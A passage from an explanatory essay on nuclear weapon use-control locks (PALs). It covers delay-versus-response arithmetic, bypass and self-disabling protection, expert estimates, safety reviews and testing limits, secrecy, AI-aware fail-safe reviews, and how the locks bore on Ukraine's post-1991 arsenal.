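
A simple inventory would have been enough to reveal the gaps in Europe if it had counted weapons with PALs, weapons with mechanical locks and unlocked weapons separately. A single total for "locked" weapons could have looked complete in 1976, when half of them still had mechanical combination locks.

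## How long would the locks hold against someone who has the weapon?

Official documents do not claim that a permissive action link is unbreakable. In *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a briefing for Congress, Woolf (2016) writes that storage and use-control features are meant to delay intruders "while security forces defeat the threat and restore control". Makers of bank safes similarly rate their products by how many minutes a skilled burglar with good tools would need to break in.

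Delay time is more useful than a claim that nobody could ever get in, because testers can measure it by giving a team a weapon, some tools and a deadline. But the result depends on who is in the team and what they know. When Sandia took over the most advanced work on use control in 1963, Stevens writes, engineers had "no performance specification" to design against, because nobody had defined the threats or the right responses to them. He defines command disablement, one protective feature, as making parts of a weapon unusable "for a time delay against a specific threat".

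A second measure is the expert labor, equipment and spare weapons an attacker would use up in bypassing the lock. A government with a weapons laboratory and its own plutonium could build a bomb instead of stealing one, so a lock is strong enough against it if breaking the lock would be slower or more expensive than building a bomb.

### The delay rule

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook, lists five things a security system should do: deter, detect, delay, deny and defeat. Detection and delay depend on each other, because guards cannot respond to an intrusion they don't know about. Time that the attacker spends before anyone notices is lost to the defenders. A barrier is therefore good enough if:

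total delay − time until detection > response time

Suppose a lock holds for six hours and armed forces need three hours to recover the weapon once they know it is in danger.

| Detection after | Delay left | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours | Forces recover the weapon with an hour to spare |
| 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours | No margin |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours | Forces arrive an hour too late |

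In the last case, the defenders could make the lock hold more than an hour longer or detect the theft more than an hour sooner, and earlier detection may be much cheaper.

Detection can be very slow. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes how the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours in 2007. Ground crews in North Dakota had loaded missiles with live warheads onto an aircraft by mistake, and several people skipped the checks that would have revealed this. The aircraft flew to Louisiana and stood unguarded on the runway for nine hours. If thieves had taken the warheads at the start, and forces had then needed three hours to respond, the locks would have had to hold for more than 39 hours.

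Response time also includes the time it takes to find the weapon. On a guarded base this may take minutes, but once thieves have driven away with a bomb, the search could take longer than the rest of the response.

The rule helps explain a dispute about Incirlik, an air base in Turkey where the United States reportedly keeps about 50 B61 bombs in underground vaults. In July 2016, part of the Turkish military attempted a coup. The government then arrested several senior officers from the base and cut off its electricity for nearly a week. Woolf reports that most experts still considered the bombs generally secure, because thieves would have to defeat the locks while American and allied forces were trying to kill them.

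That reasoning assumes that Turkey would not be the thief. The War Zone's *U.S. Reviewing Options for Pulling Nuclear Bombs Out of Turkey* warns that if the Turkish government turned against the United States, the guards would be no more than a "speed-bump" for the Turkish armed forces. Recovering the weapons might then take weeks or never happen. A state that holds weapons on its own territory, as Ukraine held Soviet warheads after 1991, can keep working on a lock for years. If no one will come to recover the weapon, a lock that only delays its use is not enough, and the only sure protection is to destroy the weapon or build it to destroy itself.

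### Guessing and bypass

Instead of guessing the code, someone might work it out by studying the lock, as a Sandia engineer did with the first electromechanical model. Long codes and limits on wrong tries don't help against someone who bypasses the lock, because bypassing it requires no code.

Peter Stein and the political scientist Peter Feaver write in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that designers recognized bypass as the real challenge from the start of work on PALs.

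According to Dan Caldwell, writing in the journal *Survival* in 1987, engineers simply attached the first PALs to the weapons' electrical circuits, and soon realized that someone could bypass them fairly easily. They then buried the device deep inside the weapon, so that an attacker would have to take much of the weapon apart to reach it.

The Los Alamos memo of January 1961 had already called for a decoder in a relatively inaccessible place. The first locks probably fell short of this because they were kits added to existing weapons, which had little room for an extra part. Some early protection also depended on secrecy. *Safety, Security, and Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter published in 1989, describes how designers disguised the switch so that people without the weapon's manual would not know what it was for. The disguise would not have worked against a thief who also stole the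 manual.

Even a weak lock could stop some of the people officials had in mind. A disturbed soldier acting alone would probably have few tools and only minutes before somebody intervened, so a buried lock that took several hours to defeat would have been more than enough. The same lock would not have been enough against an ally that seized a base, because the ally could bring in engineers and take its time.

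### Making interference ruin the weapon

In 1961, according to Stein and Feaver, scientists at the Livermore laboratory began looking for a way to make the weapon unusable if anyone interfered with the lock, rather than trying to build an indestructible lock. By 1964 tests had shown that this would work.

Kennedy's 1962 order supported the research. Stevens records that the Atomic Energy Commission moved the work from Livermore to Sandia by mid-1963, so Sandia probably deserves part of the credit for the 1964 result. By about mid-1965, Sandia had finished its development projects and shelved the technology until a customer wanted it.

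The engineers had a working method well before the armed forces asked for it. Stein and Feaver report that a perfected version went into weapons with Category D and Category F PALs. The Department of State's list shows Category D on several weapons by about 1977, so the technology may have gone unused for as long as a decade.

The government calls the modern version an active protection system. The Department of Defense handbook says that it senses attempts to reach critical components and damages or destroys those components without human involvement. The department's 1996 manual says only that such systems "may detect" tampering.

 

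An attacker who fails to defeat self-disabling protection loses the weapon, rather than just losing some time and trying again as with an ordinary barrier. This is decisive against a thief with one bomb, but less so against someone with many. Anderson writes that planners assume a renegade government would sacrifice some stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one working bomb.

For illustration, let *q* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that every failure ruins a weapon. With *n* weapons, the chance of at least one success is:

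1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 weapon | 10 weapons | 50 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

If a lock would stop a thief with one bomb 19 times out of 20, someone who had seized 50 bombs would probably get past the lock on at least one. The real chance could be higher, because this estimate assumes the attempts are independent, and a team would learn from its failures.

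Active protection also has drawbacks for the owner. If rough handling triggers it, it ruins a good weapon. Technicians have to switch it off before maintenance. Anderson writes that this takes a separate unlock code, which the military must guard as carefully as the others. Demolition charges were too small for a deeply buried lock, so the military stored them in containers that sensed tampering. A charge outside its container presumably lost that protection.

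### Disabling a weapon on purpose

The people guarding a weapon can also disable it if they are about to lose it. Stevens describes the crude method in use by 1961, in which troops would fasten explosive charges to the outside of the weapons and detonate the charges just before the enemy arrived. If that was impossible, they would burn the weapons with liquid fuel.

Blowing up the weapons created new dangers. A 1960 Los Alamos study found that, with some bomb designs, an explosion in one bomb could affect others nearby, raising concern about a nuclear detonation. Engineers called this the "popcorn" phenomenon. In 1964 the Army became worried about destroying many weapons at once at its storage sites. Sandia offered to develop a firing network that would set off the charges at different times, but no one took up the offer. The explosions could also scatter plutonium over the surrounding area.

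Another option is command disablement, which the Department of Defense describes as a manually activated, non-violent way to disable essential components.

| Method | What starts it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency destruction | Troops with explosives or fuel | Wrecks the weapon and may scatter plutonium |
| Command disablement | A person at the weapon | Disables essential components without violence |
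| Active protection | Sensors that detect interference | Damages or destroys critical components |

According to The War Zone, handlers can disable a B61 bomb fairly quickly by entering the right code. But they have to realize in time that they are losing control and be willing to ruin the weapon. They might wait too long, hoping for rescue, or attackers might kill them first. Active protection does not depend on their judgement, so it is also useful if a handler is the thief. Neither feature is on every American weapon.

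None of these methods removes the nuclear material. Rofer (2016), in *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?*, considers that thieves might take a bomb apart for its plutonium or uranium. They would then have to build a new weapon, which would take much longer than unlocking one, but a state with its own laboratories might manage it.

### How strong do experts think the locks are?

Stein and Feaver made the boldest public claim when they wrote in 1987 that even someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical resources of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. They prefaced this with "it is currently believed" but did not say who believed it. Anderson calls the same sentence an "assurance target", which suggests a goal rather than a test result.

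Feaver, a political scientist, could find out what weapons engineers thought of their locks but could hardly check whether they were right. The claim also applied only to weapons with the newest protection, not to those that still had mechanical locks. Feaver (2017) later wrote simply that a thief "would be stymied", without saying for how long.

Don Cotter had worked on PALs at Sandia from the start and had far better access. In 1987 he hinted that Category F, unlike earlier models, was inherently impossible to bypass. If he was right, Stein and Feaver overrated Category D. But Cotter was judging a technology he had spent years promoting.

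Admiral Gerald Miller was more cautious when he told a House subcommittee in March 1976 that the purpose of PALs was "to reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation". He repeatedly declined to give details because they were highly classified, so he probably knew more than he could say. His statement does not contradict the bolder claims, because he was describing the whole PAL programme, including older locks with no self-disabling protection, and his wording reads like an official definition.

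One description compares bypassing a PAL to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. People often credit it to the physicist Peter Zimmerman, but in 1989 he and Caldwell attributed it to an unnamed weapons designer. A designer would know the subject well, but nobody can check which locks this one had worked on. The designer was also describing how hard bypass "should be", which may differ from how hard it was, and even an extremely difficult bypass could still be possible.

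Much lower estimates followed the coup attempt in Turkey. Two days after it began, *The New Yorker* published an article (listed in Young 2016, *Turkey Wrap*) by Eric Schlosser, a journalist who had written a book about nuclear accidents. Consortium News' *Turkey's Nukes* quotes Schlosser as saying that "a few hours and the right tools and training" would be enough to open a vault, remove a bomb and bypass its lock. The quoted passage cites no test or engineer in support.

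Rofer thought that thieves might defeat the lock "within weeks or months" if they could escape capture for that long. Rofer had worked at Los Alamos for 35 years, but ran programmes on environmental clean-up and plutonium storage, not use control. Woolf mentions speculation that attackers with inside help could "eventually" disable the locks, but considers such a plot extremely unlikely to succeed.

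These estimates range from a few hours to never, and the difference matters most for a bomb that thieves have hidden and searchers need several days to find. Guards who can retake a bomb within an hour of an alarm have enough time even by Schlosser's estimate. A hostile government that holds the bomb indefinitely would have time to defeat the locks even by Rofer's.

Cotter's and the unnamed designer's remarks deserve the most weight, because both men or women had probably seen the hardware.

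They suggest that a small group without inside help would struggle to bypass a modern lock before searchers found the group. They are much weaker evidence about what a state could do with a weapons laboratory, several captured weapons and no deadline.

No successful bypass of a PAL is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that the locks would hold. Nobody is publicly known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon, so there have probably been few hostile attempts or none. Even if each attempt had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would all fail one time in eight (0.5³ = 12.5%). If there have been no attempts, the lack of known bypasses tells us nothing about how strong the locks are.

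Secrecy weakens the evidence further. The most serious attempts to defeat the locks have probably been official tests, and most of the results are classified. A government that found a way around its own locks would have good reason to keep it secret, at least until it had fixed every weapon with the same flaw.

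## How can anyone know that a secret safeguard works?

Most people who depend on a nuclear lock cannot examine it. Presidents, members of Congress and allied governments have to rely on what a few cleared specialists report. Stevens, who spent three decades as one of those specialists, wanted the public to understand that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". He still thought assessment was worthwhile if managers at every level supported the assessors, and if the assessors had some independence and a deep knowledge of both the technology and assessment methods. He ranked management support first.

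### Study groups

The Air Force formed its first safety study group for nuclear weapon systems in 1957. Sandia engineers began taking part in such groups in 1958, and the process became permanent in 1960. The groups apply four standards, which also date from 1960. These require measures to prevent a nuclear yield in an accident, prevent deliberate unauthorized arming or launch, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and keep weapons secure. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards did not change in substance until the department revised them to cover digital threats. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), still does not guarantee absolute prevention.

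The detailed rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014, last amended in 2021). No member of a study group may be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing the weapon under review. The group watches crews at work, usually with training or inert weapons, and examines how they authenticate orders. Each weapon system gets a review at least every five years. All members sign the report, and afterwards nobody may change it except to correct administrative errors. Members who disagree can attach a signed minority opinion.

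The group's independence is limited. The armed service responsible for the weapon convenes the group, selects its chair and decides which recommendations to accept, though it must give reasons. The group has no power of oversight and disbands once the service accepts its report. It may also draft rules that let a system with a known vulnerability stay in operation. The Department of Energy also reviews the military's safety rules and can refuse to concur (Department of Energy, 2026). But under the Department of Defense manual, officials only have to consider the Department of Energy's objections before approving the rules, whereas they must resolve any from the Joint Staff.

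Accidents and deliberate misuse call for different kinds of analysis. Engineers often analyze accidents with a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They can also assign probabilities to those failures. An unauthorized launch analysis looks for human actions that could defeat the safeguards anywhere in the system, including the launch platform and support equipment. The manual recommends probabilistic risk assessments for the two standards on accidental events, but not for the one on deliberate acts. This fits Stevens's view that use-control risks depend on the threat and "cannot meaningfully be defined probabilistically".

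### The 2026 orders

The Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the warheads, issued new versions of its own orders on August 5, 2026. One of them, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), requires evaluations of weapons, codes and production work against existing and emerging threats, and audits based on "competent, independent reviews". Routine inspections of stockpiled weapons must confirm that use-control parts meet their requirements and that nobody has altered them.

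The order also covers subversion, such as a supplier planting malicious content in a component. A corrupted part could weaken the lock or stop the weapon from working when the President orders its use, so this check protects both "always" and "never". Testing a design cannot replace this check, because even a sound design does not protect a weapon whose parts differ from the design.

A companion order from the U.S. Department of Energy requires at least two independent measures to interrupt every credible accident scenario during work on a weapon. For use control, it sets minimum and target delay times in a classified annex. Outsiders can therefore learn that a delay is required, but not how long it must be.

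### What happened when assessors found flaws

The National Security Archive's summary of Stevens's history describes several cases in which internal reviews found serious problems. In one, a safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the launch system and fire a missile. The Navy proposed corrections, but Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission thought they were not enough, and Carl Walske, who had set the numerical safety limits, agreed. Shay got a pay rise, and the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

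Stevens formally dissented from the Army's plan for deploying the Pershing II missile in Europe. The Army's computerized exercises ran the launch countdown to one second before takeoff, and he feared that somebody could turn an exercise into a real launch. An Army captain who had worked at Sandia solved the problem with a device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal.

Other warnings had much less effect. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, signed a letter arguing that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or modified for safety. Sandia staff showed officials a board of weapon parts that had been burned and crushed. Stevens remembered "mostly delaying actions" in response, and an especially angry reaction from Don Cotter. Cotter had helped to demonstrate the first PAL and by then held a senior Pentagon post.

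In the 1980s senior officials evaded questions about the W69 warhead on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. That changed only after Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* reported the problem. By the end of 1990, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney had permanently banned loading the missile on alert B-52s in peacetime.

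Specialists working in secret found all these flaws, so secrecy did not prevent discovery. But the officials who were warned often had to pay for the remedy or explain why they had approved the weapon, and secrecy helped them delay because few outsiders knew enough to press them. The Polaris and Pershing cases went better because the dissenters had a formal right to object and someone with authority or a workable solution took up the objection.

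### The 1990 panel

In the spring of 1990 the weapons laboratories recommended keeping the SRAM-A missile off alert bombers and urgently modifying nuclear artillery shells in Europe. The House Armed Services Committee then appointed its own panel of three physicists: Sidney Drell of Stanford, Charles Townes of Berkeley and John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) note in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* that the government had already taken the missiles off alert bombers temporarily, to reduce the risk of an accident that could scatter plutonium or even produce a nuclear yield.

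The full report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), came out that December. The concern arose partly from advances in computing. Engineers had relied on two-dimensional models of how a warhead would respond to an accidental explosion. Such models save computing time by assuming symmetry, but a real accident can be lopsided. When computers became powerful enough for three-dimensional models, the results showed that the earlier models had understated the danger for some warheads.

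The experts had changed their estimate of the risk, although the warheads were the same. The error was in an assumption of the old model, so repeating the calculation more carefully, or having different reviewers use the same model, would not have exposed it.

This is a reason to want a margin beyond the official limit. Stevens argued that once two designs met the agreed safety threshold, nobody should get credit for claiming that one was safer, and that the choice should depend on cost, size and weight. His rule saves money if the risk estimates are right. If a better model later shows that they were too low, a design that only just met the threshold will fail it, while one with a margin may still pass. By contrast, the U.S. Department of Energy's 2026 order treats its standards for work on weapons as a minimum and calls for further protection where practical.

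Later in the 1990s the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* reported that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, partly by retiring older weapons. The group campaigns for disarmament, so it had little reason to favour the laboratories. But its finding was about accidental nuclear explosions and is little evidence of how strong the locks are.

### Fail-safe reviews and AI

A fail-safe review covers more than a warhead. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. A commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, carried out an early review and in 1992 recommended the outside control that submarines now have. Congress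 ordered another review in its defense authorization law for fiscal year 2022.

In a September 2026 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Isabelle Williams calls on every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Williams writes that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, and could affect how leaders interpret a warning. Williams doubts that reviews can still assume, as past ones could, that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central and that engineers can test a technology adequately.

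A review limited to locks would miss much of this problem. Codes and locks would not stop a President who ordered retaliation based on an AI system's false report of an attack, just as they would not have stopped one who believed the 1979 false alarm. Qualified reviewers may also be hard to find, because few people would have, in both fields, the deep technical knowledge that Stevens considered essential. Williams observes that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

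### How many tests would be enough?

Testing can confirm a modest claim about random failures, but not an extreme one. Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. For small *p*, the expression is close to e^(−*np*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so:

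*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The table applies the rule to several nuclear requirements.

| Requirement | Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon reliability, revised goal from the early 1950s | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| One strong link in an accident | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
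| Weapon reliability, original goal | 1 in 50,000 | About 150,000 |
| Accidental detonation, per accident | 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| Accidental detonation, per lifetime in normal conditions | 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

At ten tests a day, three million trials would take more than 800 years, and a realistic fire or crash test usually destroys the hardware. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million. The early reliability goal was also impractical to confirm by testing. Stevens writes that a joint committee relaxed it because it made weapons needlessly hard to design and produce. The change also gave engineers a target they could plausibly confirm by testing.

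Real accidents provide even less evidence. The Department of Defense lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if all 32 had been comparable, that record would show only that the chance of an explosion was probably below about 9% per accident.

Engineers reduce the number of trials they need by testing parts separately. If a weapon has two strong links, 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 that analysts assign to each link. This takes 6,000 trials instead of three million, but the combined failure rate is 1 in a million only if the links fail independently, which separate tests cannot show. To confirm directly that the second link fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 failures of the first, engineers would need to see about 3,000 failures of the first link, with the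 second holding every time. If the first link fails once in 1,000 trials, that would also take three million trials. The one-in-a-million figure therefore depends mainly on engineers' understanding of how the links work and what could damage both.

### What a red team's failure shows

Even three million trials would provide little evidence about a deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for the one method that works. Stevens lists specialists in "adversary simulation" and use control at Sandia from 1961 onwards. They were an early form of red team, a group assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

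A red team that gets past a lock has proved that the lock has a flaw, but a team that fails has shown only that people with its skills, time and access did not find a flaw. Suppose that 1 specialist in 50 knows how to defeat a certain lock. A team of five specialists chosen at random would lack that knowledge about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). A team without it would probably fail in all of 100 attempts, and applying the 3/*n* rule would give a success rate below 3%. But the rule assumes that the attempts are independent, and they are not, because the team lacks the same knowledge each time. A hostile government could search for the right specialist and might succeed on the first try.

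A red team's result is most useful when the report gives the team's expertise and tools, the documents it saw, the number of devices it could ruin and the time it spent. For example, another team can check and improve on the claim that five engineers with full drawings failed in 30 days, and a delay requirement needs this kind of evidence. Results become less reliable with age because new tools may shorten the work, so the Department of Energy requires new evaluations as technology advances.

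To find a weakness like the open Minuteman lock, a team also needs instructions that permit it to examine checklists, maintenance and code handling, and to ask whether operators use the safeguard at all.

### The case for secrecy and against it

The official reason for secrecy is that some use-control information could significantly help an adversary detonate a weapon or prevent its authorized use (Department of Energy, 2010). A thief who doesn't know the design has to spend time studying the lock and may ruin the weapon in the process. Secrecy can also guard against insiders. In 1961, according to the National Security Archive, Stevens worried that manuals and training courses taught military personnel enough about the weapons to help a disloyal insider. He recommended removing unnecessary detail and giving the manuals to fewer people.

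The same restrictions keep out people who might find mistakes. Under the Department of Defense manual, even members of a safety study group may not see information on specific security vulnerabilities unless they need to know it, and the results of those restricted discussions are left out of the open findings. Secrecy also delays historical criticism. Stevens wrote a pared-down version of his history for wider circulation, but the Department of Energy raised its classification. The Archive requested the history in March 2014 and published it, with many passages removed, in November 2022.

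Outsiders also have little reason to believe official assurances. If officials would call the locks secure whether or not they had found a flaw, their statement is not evidence that the locks are secure, though it may well be true.

Cryptographers have long had a rule, set out in 1883 by the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Applied to a PAL, Kerckhoffs's principle means that the lock's strength should depend on no secret except the code. Disguising the switch in early weapons went against this principle. A lock as strong as the one Stein and Feaver described in 1987 would satisfy it.

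A government can follow the principle without publishing its design. It can build a lock that would hold against an enemy who knows everything except the code, then keep the design secret as extra protection. But designers who expect secrecy may not test the lock hard enough against such an enemy.

Public scrutiny would work less well for nuclear locks than it has for civilian ciphers, which researchers around the world can attack on their own computers. Outside researchers could not test their ideas on real weapons, and a published flaw might remain in hundreds of bombs for years while technicians replaced the parts. A single successful attack could also be catastrophic. These are good reasons to withhold design details, but they don't justify withholding every fact about how thoroughly the locks have been tested. A government could publish the number of independent reviews and the share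 of recommendations still unresolved without helping a thief much.

The 1990 panel was a compromise between secrecy and publication. Congress, which had not built the weapons, chose three reviewers with access to secret information, and they signed a public report. This gave outsiders better evidence than the laboratories' assurance alone, but they still had to trust the reviewers, one of whom had run a weapons laboratory.

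### What a mathematical proof would add

A proof can cover more cases than anyone could test. For example, a lock with a four-digit code might be designed to disable itself after ten wrong tries. Testers could enter all 10,000 codes on a set of locks, but they could not enter all 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of ten tries (10,000¹⁰), and one of those sequences might mistakenly reset the counter that tracks wrong tries. If engineers can describe the lock's logic precisely, they may be able to prove that no sequence resets the counter, and a computer can check each step of the proof.

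The proof would apply only to the lock's description. It would not show that the factory built the lock to match, that heat or radiation could not change its behaviour, or that nobody could wire around it. A proof can include physical effects only if engineers have modelled them, and their models can be wrong. The 1990 findings show that even a flawless proof based on the two-dimensional model would have given the wrong answer about some warheads.

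Engineers also have to choose the right property to prove. A proof that the Minuteman launch panel worked only with every dial at zero would have been as misleading as a test showing the same thing. To expose the problem, the engineers would have had to try to prove that no crew could launch without information from higher headquarters, and they would have failed.

For people inside the secret programme, a proof could rule out a large class of design errors and let red teams concentrate on the hardware, the codes and the crews. Outsiders would gain less. A government could publish the proof and the lock's logic and keep only the codes secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle would allow, but people without access to the weapons would still have to take its word that the locks inside them matched the published design.

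## What happens when one state depends on another state's locks?

A state that relies on another government's nuclear locks has more at stake than a citizen who must trust official assurances. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but the codes and the command system stayed in Moscow. A decade later, American officials considered supplying locks to Pakistan, which feared that they might contain a hidden switch.

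Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996. Historians who have worked in the archives think Ukraine's lack of the codes played a smaller part in that decision than the common explanation, that the weapons were useless without them, suggests.

### Weapons in Ukraine, codes in Moscow

More than 4,500 nuclear weapons were in Ukraine at the end of 1991, according to *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). More than half were tactical weapons, meant for the battlefield, and all had gone to Russia by May 1992. About 1,900 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers remained.

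Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the marshal who commanded the former Soviet forces held launch authority. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* describes a December 1991 agreement that let Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan veto the use of weapons on their territory. The leaders were to consult over a special telephone. But *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) reports that Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree allowing him to skip the call in an emergency.

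No equipment enforced Ukraine's veto. President Leonid Kravchuk wanted a "blocking button" that would stop a launch. Budjeryn (2022) recounts in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* that in April 1992 the director of Khartron, a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems, told him nobody could add one without Russian consent. By September Kravchuk had arranged to exchange codes with the general who commanded the missiles in Ukraine. The arrangement worked only if the general chose to consult Kravchuk after receiving an order from Moscow.

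Pifer, one of the American diplomats who spoke with Ukrainian officials, recalls them describing a stronger veto, under which no missile would be launched unless Kravchuk also gave an order. The weaker version is more convincing because it fits what Khartron's director had said, and the officials had an obvious reason to sound in control.

The Russian system therefore kept Ukraine from launching the missiles but gave it no reliable way to stop Moscow from launching them. Kravchuk asked why Ukrainians should "suffer retaliation if the decision is not made in Ukraine". Sinovets and Budjeryn find that parliament also cared more about preventing a launch than about being able to order one.

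It is less clear who guarded the warheads. Budjeryn's book suggests that a Russian directorate controlled the storage sites, but retired Russian officers told Pifer that Ukrainian personnel had sole custody. Budjeryn's 2022 article may explain part of the disagreement. The guards at the central storage sites had sworn loyalty to Ukraine by mid-1993, while the top missile commanders kept their Soviet oath until early 1994.

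### How long would Ukraine have needed?

According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, published estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain launch control range from 6 to 18 months. Senior Russian officers told *Time* magazine in the early 1990s that it would take six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who estimated 12 to 18 months.

These are judgements rather than test results, and the Russian officers also had a motive to sound alarmed, because doing so put pressure on Ukraine to disarm. Russian and American intelligence reportedly detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system in 1993, but historians have not been able to confirm this.

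The estimates are short partly because Ukrainian firms had helped build the Soviet system. Monolit, a firm in Kharkiv, made devices that blocked unauthorized access to Soviet missiles. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, thought Ukraine's easiest course was to build its own guidance and blocking equipment for one type of missile, which would have made the Russian codes unnecessary.

Each type of weapon presented a different problem. The figures below come from Budjeryn's article and from Sinovets and Budjeryn, and some of the counts differ between the two sources.

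| Weapons | Number in Ukraine | Obstacle to Ukrainian use | Value for deterring Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-24 missiles | 46, with 460 warheads | Command system in Moscow, guidance made in Russia | Poor, because they could not hit anything closer than 2,700 km |
| SS-19 missiles | 130, with 780 warheads | Command system in Moscow, though Ukraine had made the guidance | Better, because they could reach Moscow, but their service life ended in 1998 |
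| Bombers with cruise missiles | 44 bombers and roughly 600 to 1,070 missiles | PALs on the missiles, and warheads stored apart from the aircraft | Good, with the weakest safeguards of the long-range weapons |
| Tactical weapons | 2,600 to 2,900 | Possibly no PALs | None after May 1992, when the last ones left |

Ukraine could most easily have taken over the SS-24, because a Ukrainian factory had built it, but the missile's long minimum range made it nearly useless against European Russia. The cruise missiles were a more realistic threat. Blair called their PALs "just gimmicks designed to buy time", and the Ukrainian air force reportedly had custody of both the missiles and the bombers.

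It is uncertain whether the tactical weapons had locks at all. A Russian general who ran nuclear storage from 1992 said that not all of his country's forces had PALs until 1993. Sinovets infers that the tactical weapons in Ukraine probably had none, or that Russian officers could not be sure whether they did. When Kravchuk suspended the transfers in February 1992, Russian officials threatened that the weapons might be destroyed where they were.

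Tactical weapons, which had the most doubtful locks, left first, which suggests that Moscow could wait longer to remove weapons it believed were locked. But tactical weapons were also much easier to move than missiles in silos, and the Soviet military had been quietly withdrawing them from outlying republics since the late 1980s. The chain of command also helped. A Ukrainian interviewed by RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, recalls that officers in Ukraine obeyed when their superiors told them to send the weapons away.

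### How much did the locks decide?

Even if the codes had been the main obstacle, Ukraine would have had time to overcome them. The longest estimate for gaining control is 18 months, and 25 months passed between the agreements of December 1991 and the January 1994 deal in which Kravchuk agreed to give up the remaining warheads.

There is no good evidence that Ukraine tried to take operational control of the missiles. The chief of its general staff told Sinovets that nobody ever asked his officers to plan for it. Kravchuk and Yuriy Kostenko, the politician who argued most persistently for keeping some of the missiles for a time, also said that the government never seriously considered it. They were speaking more than twenty years later, and many documents are still secret. But a foreign ministry memorandum from February 1993 supports their accounts, since it gives far more attention to sanctions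 and isolation than to deterrence.

Cost was a serious obstacle for Ukraine. In mid-1993 its space agency estimated that a uranium enrichment plant, a warhead factory and a guidance system for the SS-24 missile would together cost $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected to spend another $400–500 million a year on reprocessing nuclear material once the warheads wore out, in five to ten years. Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and it depended on Russia for fuel for the nuclear power stations that supplied about 30% of its energy.

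Even if Ukraine had unlocked the warheads, it would still have had to maintain them. According to an account in the journal Russia in Global Affairs, one centre in Moscow had managed all warhead maintenance, and emergency work had to be done at the manufacturer's site. Ukraine had some leverage because its missile factory serviced missiles based in Russia. A Ukrainian missile designer proposed servicing those missiles in exchange for warhead maintenance.

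A 1994 deal then gave Ukraine more reason to disarm than to delay. Russia supplied reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States paid to dismantle the missiles and bombers. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that December and received security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia broke those assurances in 2014 and again in 2022.

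Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that Ukraine's leaders were not used to thinking of nuclear weapons as a deterrent. They point out that India, Pakistan and North Korea started with less technology and still built arsenals. Their argument probably understates how much Ukraine needed Western money and recognition in those years, but it is a good reason to doubt that the locks decided whether Ukraine kept the weapons.

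Because of the locks, Ukraine still could not have become a working nuclear power by doing nothing. It would have needed a large engineering programme, which Russia and the United States might well have noticed. The need for such a programme gave diplomats time to act.

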